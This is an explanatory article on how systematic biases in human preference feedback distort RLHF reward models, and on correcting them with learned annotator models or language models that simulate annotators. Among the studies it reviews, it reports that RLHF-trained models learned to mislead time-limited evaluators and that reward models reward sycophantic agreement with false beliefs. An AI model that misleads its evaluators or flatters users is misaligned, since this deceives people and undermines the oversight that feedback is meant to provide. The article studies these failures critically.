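# Using language models as simulated humans to correct biased preference feedback

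## Why can't errors in human preference feedback be treated as random noise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mainly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model first learns to continue text by training on a vast collection of documents, then learns through RLHF which continuations people like. The judgements come from annotators, many of them crowdworkers or contractors paid to compare or rate answers.

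Some annotator mistakes are systematic, so they don't average out in a large dataset the way random noise would. Standard RLHF treats all mistakes as random. But if many annotators consistently trust a confident tone, a model trained on their choices learns to sound confident. Some researchers therefore want to correct the choices, in some cases by using a language model to simulate the annotator.

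### From choices to a training signal

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method into three steps. First, annotators give feedback on the model's outputs, often by picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. Second, developers train a separate network, the reward model, to give each answer to a prompt a single score, called the reward, so that the answers annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Third, developers train the language model to produce answers with a high reward, with a penalty to keep it from changing too much from its starting point. In this third step, the reward model replaces the annotators and scores answers they never saw.

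The approach has its roots in revealed preference theory, the economists' idea that one can learn what people want from what they choose. That inference needs an annotator model: an account of how preferences turn into choices. The standard one in RLHF fits on a line:

P(A chosen over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably people choose the better answer. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the better answer. With β = 1, they choose the better answer 73% of the time when its reward is one unit higher, and 95% of the time when it is three units higher. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model, and researchers who infer people's goals from their behaviour call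 it the Boltzmann-rational model.

Developers fit the reward model by searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The data constrain only the product of β and the reward gap, so developers usually set β to 1 and let the scale of the rewards adjust instead.

A fixed β makes the strong assumption that the chance of a mistake depends only on the gap in reward. Two equally good answers must each be chosen half the time, whatever their length or tone. A tired annotator must be as reliable as a fresh one, and a question about surgery must be as easy to judge as a joke. Most importantly, people must be right more often than wrong on every pair where one answer is better, however hard the pair is. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, points out that the usual practice of collecting one label per pair also assumes that a different annotator, or a different framing of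 the task, would have revealed the same underlying preference.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

Suppose that answer B is better than answer A by one unit of reward. That unit is the annotators' latent preference, meaning what they would prefer apart from any bias. A sounds confident and B hedges. If people followed the formula with β = 1, they would choose A in logistic(−1), or 27%, of comparisons. Now suppose that every annotator, without noticing, adds 1.5 units to A for its tone. The gap as they feel it is 0.5 in A's favour, and they choose A logistic(0.5), or about 62%, of the time. (The example stipulates that tone is worth nothing; whether a given lean really is an error can itself be a matter of dispute.)

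The developer sees only the 62%, which the formula converts to a reward gap of 0.5/β in favour of A. The gap is 0.5 if β = 1, 2 if β = 0.25, and 0.05 if β = 10. No positive β ranks B above A. A negative β would, but it describes people who prefer worse answers, and it would reverse all the comparisons that the annotators got right.

Collecting more comparisons makes a developer more confident in the wrong answer. In a sample of 100, the share of votes for A will usually land between 53% and 72%, which leaves a cautious developer some doubt. In a sample of 10,000, the range narrows to between 61% and 63%, which removes that doubt.

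Other kinds of error do far less damage, as the same pair of answers shows:

| How annotators judge | Share choosing A | Fitted reward gap with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No tone effect, β = 1 | 27% | B ahead by 1.00 |
| No tone effect, much less reliable (β = 0.2) | 45% | B ahead by 0.20 |
| Half add 1.5 for A's tone, half subtract 1.5 | 35% | B ahead by 0.62 |
| Everyone adds 1.5 for A's tone | 62% | A ahead by 0.50 |

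Careless annotators and annotators with opposing tastes both shrink the gap, but B still comes out ahead with enough votes. Only the bias that annotators share reverses the order.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that stress shifts annotators' judgement. They have not yet carried out their proposed test of this, but their reasoning about which errors average out applies to any influence on a choice. Effects that are independent across annotators and centred on a stable preference act as extra noise, which averaging reduces. A persistent shift remains after averaging, even when annotators err independently. Correlation between annotators is a separate problem because it reduces the number of independent observations in the data. Agreement among annotators is also poor evidence of accuracy, since people with the same bias agree with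 one another.

A reward model usually trains on many different pairs of answers rather than many judgments of the same pair, and it learns what the preferred answers have in common. If annotators choose confident answers more often than their quality warrants, the reward model scores confident answers higher in general, including on topics that no annotator judged.

The third step of RLHF then enlarges the error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with a user's belief even when it is false. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores. Even then, if the choice formula can reproduce the annotators' choices, a bias towards agreement in those choices passes into the reward. This bias is the average log-odds of annotators preferring the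 agreeing answer, taken over pairs that compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one. A simple majority for agreement is not enough, because a few pairs in which almost everyone rejects the agreeing answer can outweigh many pairs in which it wins narrowly.

Training against the reward multiplies the odds of each answer by an exponential of its score. If a model starts out giving the confident answer A and the better answer B equally often, the fitted gap of 0.5 in A's favor raises A's share from 50% to 62% after one unit of training pressure and to 88% after four. Under the true rewards, four units would have cut A's share to 2%.

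Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's wrong belief. For each question in which the user voiced such a belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them all with the models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When a reward model picked the best of several answers, adding more candidates made the output more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. This test examined reward models, not the annotators whose preferences trained them, but experiments with people provide some of the missing evidence. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than that of other answers. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval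 Gap* (2026) reports that users rated an objective persona lower on respect than an ordinary assistant or either of two sycophantic personas. However, many annotators judge answers to other people's prompts, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that they favor agreement less than people judging answers to their own prompts.

### What people miss when they judge AI outputs

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of a confident tone like the one in the worked example. The researchers instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then asked crowdworkers, who couldn't see the instruction, to mark errors. Compared with the researchers' own marking of a subset, crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68,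 though this may be because good answers strike people as assertive.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined how such weaknesses affect training. After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but the rate at which evaluators with a time limit accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming tasks.

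More recent work has found errors that have less to do with style, including some in judgments of summaries. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if the source document supports every sentence in it, yet most benchmarks collect a single human verdict on the whole summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators apply this strict rule. They had five language models judge each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks against the source, then combined the sentence verdicts using either the minimum, which fails a summary for one bad sentence, or the mean, which gives partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one false sentence gets 0 by the minimum and 0.67 by the mean. On two benchmarks, the human verdicts tracked the mean more closely than the minimum for all five models, and on the other two they did so for three of the five. On the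 largest benchmark, with 20,000 summaries, the most accurate model's scores had a correlation with the human verdicts of 0.47 using the mean and 0.39 using the minimum.

Errors by the language models could produce a pattern like this, since one false alarm lowers the minimum to zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the models against manual labels and found their error rates low enough for the comparison to hold. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had objected to in summaries that humans had approved, and found that the source did not support 61 of them. The share of human-approved summaries with a sentence flagged this way varied widely, from 2% on one benchmark to 40% on another. Some of the errors are stray text from web pages, which a reader might accept as harmless. Still, annotators who judge by general impression will favour a long answer that is mostly right,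 and a larger panel of such annotators will approve the same false sentence.

Another kind of error arises when people know the AI's answer before they check it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 106 freelancers to work through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The researchers told participants that GPT-4 was usually right but sometimes wrong; it was right on 75% of the questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and gave a second estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate.

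Doing research only partly helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones. They became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. The second wave of participants received a $15 bonus per correct answer, but this did not remove the effect. Half of the participants also had a list of AI-written questions to look into, which did not improve their final accuracy (73%, against 74% for the rest). Ten people who never saw an AI answer also reached 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study.

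In a separate study by the same team, 192 crowdworkers could question a language model freely. They moved towards its original answer even when that answer was wrong, though only about half as far as when it was right. Their final accuracy was 71%, compared with 75% for the model alone. Some of this deference is sensible, since a person who knows nothing about surgery does well to trust a source that is right three times in four. But it makes for poor training feedback, because the resulting errors all fall on the model's own mistakes, which feedback is meant to correct.

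Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found the same concentration on a larger scale. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans or deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Committees of three, deciding by plurality, were right on 62.5% of items without help and on 61.7% when an AI model offered them up to three candidate answers. Although the average barely changed, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that the AI got wrong and rose by about 7 points on items that it got right. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the conditions may account for part of the change. Still, giving annotators an AI assistant to correct their errors may lead them to adopt the assistant's mistakes.

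Evidence on citations suggests that such biases are not constant, which would prevent a developer from measuring them once and subtracting them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a public website where users compared answers from two chatbots with web access, and gathered 12,652 votes. They added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula to see which were associated with winning. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported the claim beside them and almost as high, 0.273, for citations to irrelevant pages. The analysis is correlational, and answers with many citations may differ in other ways that users value.

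On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred citations that supported the text, and their preference for longer answers was less than half as strong. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found that human judges of research answers favour varied but fewer citations, and penalise mismatches between the text and the reference list. Subtracting a fixed citation bonus from every vote might improve the earlier dataset but would damage these two.

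Ordinary quality checks offer little protection against these errors. Wu had 50 annotators choose between AI answers and then justify their choices, but 200 times the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Annotators did not notice 91% of these swaps. Because the swaps came after the choices, the result does not prove that the choices were wrong, but it does show that annotators' explanations are a weak safeguard.

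Wu also trained reward models on data with deliberately reversed labels. Reversing a random 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy on comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that few audits would detect. At 30%, reversing the clearest pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. A small bonus for tone or length would probably decide the vote in close pairs too. Wu argues that techniques for cleaning up independent random noise are poorly suited to errors with this much structure.

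*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in the human supervision of AI. The remedy considered here is to replace the fixed formula with a model of how a particular annotator reached their judgement of a particular item. This model can be learned from data, or a language model can play the annotator. Training can then use it to infer the latent preference from the recorded choice, and give less weight to a vote for a confident answer when the annotator probably chose it for its confidence.

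## Can a model of the annotator be learned from the annotator's choices?

In the worked example, annotators preferred answer B by 1 unit but added 1.5 for A's confident tone, which put A ahead by 0.5, so 62% chose it. A developer who sees only the votes can't distinguish this from other explanations. Annotators might have no bias and prefer A by 0.5, or they might prefer A by 2 and mark it down by 1.5 for sounding arrogant. Both accounts predict 62%, as does any other preference and bias that add up to 0.5. With more votes, the developer could estimate the sum more precisely but still couldn't tell how much of it was bias.

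Votes on other pairs are of limited help. If tone and quality vary separately across the data, a developer can work out that a confident tone is worth 1.5 units to annotators, but not whether those units are a mistake or part of what annotators want. The size of the mistake is therefore not identifiable, which is the statistical term for a quantity that even unlimited data could not determine.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

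Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They describe a person using a reward R and a planner p. The reward scores every action in every situation. The planner takes a reward and returns a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. All of the person's biases, blind spots and limits belong to the planner. An annotator model is a planner for someone who compares answers. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a planner and a reward such that p(R) = π.

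Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p maps R to π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives, so that p(R) = π. The observed behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward, including one under which everything the person did was very bad.

That planner is contrived, but more natural ones cause the same problem. Someone who perfectly maximises r does the same thing as someone who perfectly minimises −r, because the action with the highest r is also the action with the lowest −r. For any planner, a second one that flips the sign of the reward before acting on it makes the same choices when given −r. In the choice formula, replacing β with −β and r with −r leaves every probability unchanged. RLHF developers resolve this ambiguity by setting β to a positive number, which is an assumption about people that doesn't come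 from the data.

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour already knew of two milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward changes no decision, so the scale doesn't matter. Some different rewards also lead to the same behaviour in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching a perfectly rational person in enough other environments. Further observation can't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because they assume the observer knows the whole policy from the start. They also use an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever an AI system does without knowing the true reward, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

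### Preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would work here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and follows π by reflex.
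- The person wants exactly what π does, for its own sake, and never errs.
- The person hates exactly what π does, and unerringly picks what they hate.

Each account needs a description of π and a few extra lines of code. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward produces π, so a program for the explanation needs only a little more code to become a program for π. For annotators, the second account implies that they wanted everything they voted for, including the citations of irrelevant pages.

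A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, since it must record how strong each bias is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, the effect of an irrelevant number on a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of their choices would have to include the size of the effect for each product and person. It would also have to distinguish error from taste, which people do differently across cultures and even from one occasion to the next.

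This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. Program length also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the right answer is a single character long. The argument about the sign-flipped version needs no conjecture, because in any ordinary language that version is only about one line longer than the original. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot separate what a person wants from its exact opposite. Counting running time as well as program length does not change this result.

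Yet people judge one another's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation alone. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning could tell them apart if they knew what each step represented. Watching her play hands in which she knows Bob's cards would also help, but only if the observer already assumes that her goal stays the same.

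Paul Christiano had raised a similar worry in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In this problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considered the problem wide open even without practical obstacles.

Christiano attributed the problem to the way developers improve models, which is by making their predictions more accurate. A perfectly accurate model of the annotators in the worked example would choose A 62% of the time, reproducing their mistake. To do better than the annotators, a developer also needs an error model that identifies which of their choices to discard, and predictive accuracy doesn't measure how well it does this. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair". He allowed that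 a simple one may be good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that it would work for subjects like designing a city or running a company, which annotators also judge answers about.

### Which assumptions make the problem solvable?

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for the weakest assumptions that would let a developer learn the planner from data. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This excludes explanations that use a different planner for each task, but it doesn't exclude the sign-flipped twin, which is as stable across tasks as the original. They therefore added one of two further assumptions.

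The first assumption is that the person is close to optimal. This rules out the twin, who minimises their own reward and so is as far from optimal as possible. For annotators, it means assuming that most choices are roughly right, which helps only indirectly in finding the wrong ones.

The second is that the developer knows the person's reward in some tasks. The developer can see the person's mistakes in those tasks, learn the planner from them, and apply it where the reward is unknown. With annotators, the known tasks could be questions with an answer key. Suppose annotators compare pairs of equally correct answers and choose the confident one 82% of the time. The formula converts this to a lean of 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 from the gap of 0.5 between A and B correctly puts B ahead by 1.

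The correction assumes that annotators lean by the same amount on questions with and without a key. If they lean by only 0.5 on the questions without a key, A and B are tied, and the correction produces a false preference for B. The conflicting evidence on how users reward citations gives some reason to doubt this assumption. Shah and colleagues themselves call it a strong one, because people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

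Other researchers assume a more specific planner. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers people who compare short stretches of a robot's behaviour. It assumes that they score each stretch by the reward collected in it plus the value they expect from where it ends. One simulated person in the study believes that the robot can walk through walls and another does not, so the two expect very different values from the same position. If people choose as this model describes, a developer can recover the reward even when their beliefs are false.

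A developer could also experiment on the person, since choices alone may not reveal a bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies users who repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results, while an observer sees only their choices. Suppose an option succeeds 20% of the time and a user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The option then seems to succeed 60% of the time, so the user will always behave identically to an unbiased user whose option really does succeed 60% of the time. In simulations, classifiers trained on 10,000 histories of each type of user did no better than chance at telling the two types apart.

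Confirmation bias is easier to identify if the observer can intervene. Here, the bias means that the surer users are of an option, the more readily they dismiss its bad results. Biechy and colleagues made simulated users' favoured option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave it up and biased ones stayed with it, and after 16 forced failures an observer could tell the two groups apart about 95% of the time. The same test can miss a bias that does not depend on belief, so the observer must already know what kind of bias to look for. It is still unknown whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues also warn that so many failures would drive real users away, and argue for a strict ban on fabricating results.

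### Learning the planner in a simulated world

Shah and colleagues tested their two sets of assumptions on simulated choosers, whose true rewards they knew. Each chooser moved around random 14-by-14 grids containing walls and seven squares with positive or negative rewards. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. One chooser planned optimally and five had a bias:

- A myopic chooser saw only nearby rewards.
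- A naive chooser gave in to small rewards on the way to large ones.
- A sophisticated chooser foresaw that temptation and took a longer, riskier path around it.
- An overconfident chooser underestimated the risk of slipping.
- An underconfident chooser overestimated it.

Each of the six also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann-rational model. That made twelve choosers in all.

Both learning methods represent the planner as a neural network that takes a grid and its rewards and outputs a policy. Both use 8,000 demonstrations, each a full policy for one grid. The first method is given the rewards for 7,000 of these. It trains the network to reproduce the chooser's policies from those rewards, then freezes the network and searches for the rewards that make it reproduce the other 1,000 policies.

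The second method works without any known rewards. It first trains the network on 7,000 extra policies from a simulated optimal agent, which builds in the assumption that the chooser is close to optimal. It then uses the network to make initial estimates of the rewards, and adjusts the network and the estimates together until they fit the chooser's behaviour.

For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then inferred rewards without adapting it to the chooser. They also tried an exact planning algorithm that assumes a nearly optimal chooser. To score each method, they planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the best possible true reward the resulting plan earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the chooser's moves when the walls changed but the rewards stayed the same.

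| Method | Reward recovered, average of 12 choosers | Reward recovered, optimal chooser | Moves predicted, optimal chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal chooser | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational chooser | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
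| The same without the near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. The gains were largest for the noisy naive and sophisticated choosers, for whom the first method recovered almost 99% of the reward and the Boltzmann assumption about 75%. But for the noisy overconfident chooser, the Boltzmann assumption recovered more, 84% compared with 79% for the first method.

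Shah and colleagues nonetheless called their findings mixed, because the neural network introduced errors of its own. For an optimal chooser, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward and the learned planners about 87%. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support that conclusion for the six choosers without noise. The exact planner beat both learned planners on all six, even though its assumption about the chooser was wrong for five. For a noisy but otherwise optimal chooser, however, the exact planner recovered only 8.7%, against 91% for both learned planners. How well the exact planner did with a wrong assumption therefore depended on how the assumption was wrong, which a developer with real annotators would not know.

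The last column of the table supports Christiano's argument. Without the near-optimal start, joint training predicted the optimal chooser's moves better than any other method but recovered almost none of the reward. It had found a different combination of network and rewards that fitted the behaviour, as the impossibility result allows. The exact planner recovered the rewards best but made the worst predictions. All the prediction scores are modest, partly because many squares have several equally good moves. A developer who picked the most predictive of the six methods would have picked the one with the worst rewards. Researchers who test annotator models on held-out choices run the same risk, because a model can score well and still be completely wrong about what the annotators prefer.

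Later work suggests that much of the network's error was an engineering problem. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) drop the planner and train a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples where the reward is known. On the 2019 benchmark, their network came close to the maximum for every type of chooser and always matched or beat Shah and colleagues' first method. Schwarzer and colleagues also proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, this approach extracts all the information about the reward that the behaviour contains.

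They then tried it on a simulated robot arm that circled the mirror image of its goal. An observer who assumed the arm was circling its goal would send it to the wrong place. With 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states in each, a robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 93% of the distance to the true goal, against 96% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Known rewards had allowed the method to recognise the reversal. The method needs many labels, though. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the figure fell to 50%, and on a harder task that involved picking up an object it fell to 2%.

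The guarantee also holds only if behaviour in use comes from the same distribution as behaviour in training, which is the stability assumption again. It doesn't cover a developer who trains such a network on annotators' votes about arithmetic, where the right answers are known, and then applies it to votes about political essays.

### What does it help to know the type of error?

A developer who knows what kind of mistake people make, but not how large it is, can take a middle course between assuming a planner and learning one from scratch. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They started from the standard method for optimal planning, which values an action at its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what can follow, and changed one part at a time. Heavier discounting gives a short-sighted chooser, distorted probabilities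 give an optimist or a pessimist, and replacing the best action with a random draw that favours better ones gives a Boltzmann-rational chooser. All the choosers were simulated, so they could compare each inferred reward with the true one.

When the observer knew the exact planner, irrational choosers often revealed more about their rewards than rational ones did. In small random environments, this held for at least one setting of every type of irrationality except a distorted sense of gains and losses. A bias can make behaviour depend on details of the reward that would not affect a rational chooser. In one grid, a rational chooser always walks round a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, whatever the smaller one is worth. A short-sighted chooser goes for the smaller reward whenever it is worth anything, so the observer learns whether it has any value. In a driving simulation with four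 possible rewards, a far-sighted driver's behaviour removed almost none of the observer's uncertainty, while the most short-sighted driver's removed about half.

Random error can also reveal how much better one answer is than another. A perfectly reliable annotator picks the better answer whether it is ahead by one unit or by three. Less reliable annotators pick it more often when it is ahead by three, so how often they err indicates the size of the gap.

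These gains can turn into losses when the planner is wrong. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased chooser as Boltzmann-rational could leave the observer worse off than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Approximate knowledge of the bias was much better. An observer who assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong strength often did better than one who assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed horizon and heavy discounting, also did less harm than assuming Boltzmann-rationality.

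The worked example shows why a rough correction can be enough. The annotators' true lean towards the confident answer is 1.5, and the observed gap in its favour is 0.5. A developer who guesses a lean of 1 puts B ahead by 0.5, and one who guesses 2 puts B ahead by 1.5. Both get the size of the gap wrong, but any guess above 0.5 ranks the answers correctly. This assumes that the developer has good grounds, from a source other than the votes, for thinking that annotators overvalue confidence.

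Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, make a weaker assumption about the form of people's errors, that each person's errors are consistent. Their example is someone with three routes to work who takes a slightly longer one four days in a row. The Boltzmann-rational model treats each day's deviation as an independent error and, if the reward stays fixed, still predicts the shortest route on day five. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential rule to whole policies instead of single journeys. A policy's probability is proportional to e^(βJ), where J is its expected total reward, and each observed action updates the probabilities of all the policies. Four days on the longer route make the policies that take it much more likely, so the model predicts that route again.

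They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted players' moves no better than chance. The new model had used no human data before the game began and had less than three minutes of play to adapt to each person, but it did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate a separate set of human games.

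Laidlaw and Dragan knew the reward in this game, because players score by delivering soup. They left inferring unknown rewards to future work, and consistent choices alone aren't enough to do it. If an annotator has picked the confident answer in 40 comparisons, the model can learn to expect the same in the next one, but those choices don't show whether the annotator has a steady bias toward confident answers or simply likes them better.

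### Tests with people

The Overcooked recordings are unusual in this literature because they come from real people. Shah and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, Schwarzer and colleagues and *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* all tested their methods on simulated choosers, and even Laidlaw and Dragan used a simulated partner when they tested whether their model helps an AI system cooperate. Simulated choosers have the biases their programmers gave them, usually one at a time, whereas real annotators have many at once, including some that nobody has described.

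Schwarzer and colleagues cite several earlier studies that fitted planners to human demonstrations in tasks with known rewards. Some estimated how reliably people chose good actions, or what people wrongly believed about how their environment worked. Another estimated drivers' skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit an obstacle. These studies show that researchers can use known rewards to learn about real people, at least where the goal is as obvious as avoiding a crash.

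*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trains people to choose as a preference model assumes, rather than fitting the model to their choices. Participants learned to compare stretches of behaviour using a chosen formula, for example by how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. Rewards learned from their choices led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from a control group's. This was also true when participants trained in one domain and gave their preferences in another, even though the formula did not fit their choices in the second domain significantly better than it fit the control group's. This is more evidence, this time from people, that how well a model fits choices is a poor guide to the quality of the learned reward.

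Training annotators brings their choices closer to the formula, but someone still has to decide which formula they should follow. Training also doesn't correct votes that developers have already collected.

Chan and colleagues explain why it is so hard to test reward inference directly on people. A researcher could ask participants what they want, observe their behaviour and check whether a method recovers the stated wants from it. But the statements may also be biased, and the researcher would need a planner to interpret them. Answer keys avoid this difficulty for factual questions, because the researcher can reasonably assume that annotators want the correct answer. The study of confirmation bias in law and surgery questions used this approach. No answer key exists for which of two condolence letters is kinder, so a developer who wants to correct votes on the letters must assume that annotators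 err there much as they do on questions with a key.

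## How can a language model correct a biased choice?

Where no answer key exists, a language model is another possible source of outside information about annotators' mistakes. Its training text contains a great deal about how people reason and go wrong, and it can comment on any pair of answers, including two condolence letters. Developers can give such a model one of three roles:

| Role of the language model | Question put to it | What happens to a vote for A |
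|---|---|---|
| Simulated annotator | How often would people who prefer A choose A, and how often would people who prefer B? | It shifts the estimate of what the annotator prefers |
| Bias detector | How likely is it that a bias produced this vote? | It counts for less |
| AI judge | Which answer is better? | It stands, or the developer deletes or reverses it |

These roles require different abilities. A simulated annotator has to predict what people will choose, which it could do without being able to tell which answer is better. An AI judge has to identify the better answer and doesn't need to understand how people choose. A bias detector needs some of both abilities, since recognising a mistake usually requires some idea of the right answer.

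### Working backwards from the choice

Suppose that people who prefer the confident answer A choose it 95% of the time, and that people who prefer B still choose A 70% of the time because of its tone. Both figures come from a simulated annotator. Before seeing a vote, the developer considers the two preferences equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then weighs each preference by how often it leads to the observed vote:

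P(prefers A, given a vote for A) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 58%

P(prefers B, given a vote for B) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 86%

Most people vote for A whatever they prefer, so a vote for A is weak evidence of what someone prefers, while a vote for B is much stronger evidence because it goes against this bias.

The developer can train the reward model on these percentages instead of the votes. If everyone prefers B, 70% of the votes go to A, and each counts as 58% for A. The other 30% go to B, and each counts as 14% for A. The average is 45% for A, so the reward model scores B slightly higher even though most people voted for A.

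Several votes on the same pair give stronger evidence than one. If ten annotators share a preference and err independently, each vote for A multiplies the odds in A's favour by 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, and each vote for B multiplies the odds in B's favour by 6. If eight people choose A and two choose B, there is a 76% chance that all ten actually prefer B. If nine choose A and one chooses B, the chance is 28%.

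If A and B start out equally likely to be the preferred option, one vote for A makes B likelier only if people who prefer B choose A more often than people who prefer A do. If the developer already expects B to be preferred, B can remain likelier after a vote for A. For example, the vote might lower the probability of B from 80% to 75%. The conclusion then depends on the starting estimate, which the developer has to get from another source, perhaps an AI judge.

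The result also depends heavily on the 70%. If the true figure is 40%, a vote for A should count as 70% for A, and if it is 90%, the vote should count as 51%. We can't tell from the votes alone which figure is right, so any error in the simulated annotator's figure leads to an error in the inferred preference.

Researchers have already used language models in this way to infer people's goals from what they say. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) describes an assistant for puzzles in which a person and a robot fetch keys and unlock doors. The person might say "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys. For each possible goal, the assistant works out a joint plan and the requests that would fit it. A language model gives the probability that someone making each request would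 use the person's words, and the assistant uses Bayes' rule to turn these probabilities into a probability for each goal. The assistant identified goals far more accurately than OpenAI's image-and-text model GPT-4V, and its inferences closely matched those of human raters. However, it uses the language model only to account for the person's wording, and still relies on the Boltzmann-rational model, with its β, to account for their actions.

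*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) skips the planning step and prompts a language model to role-play a person with a given goal. The model gives the words "I want a cake" a higher probability when it plays someone who wants cocoa than when it plays someone who wants noodles. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) applies the same idea to actions, such as walking towards one restaurant when another is closed. To finish the inference, it compares calculating the updated probabilities with asking the language model for them. Asking the model is simpler, but it makes a simulated annotator harder to distinguish from an AI judge, because the developer can no longer see which assumptions about people produced the answer.

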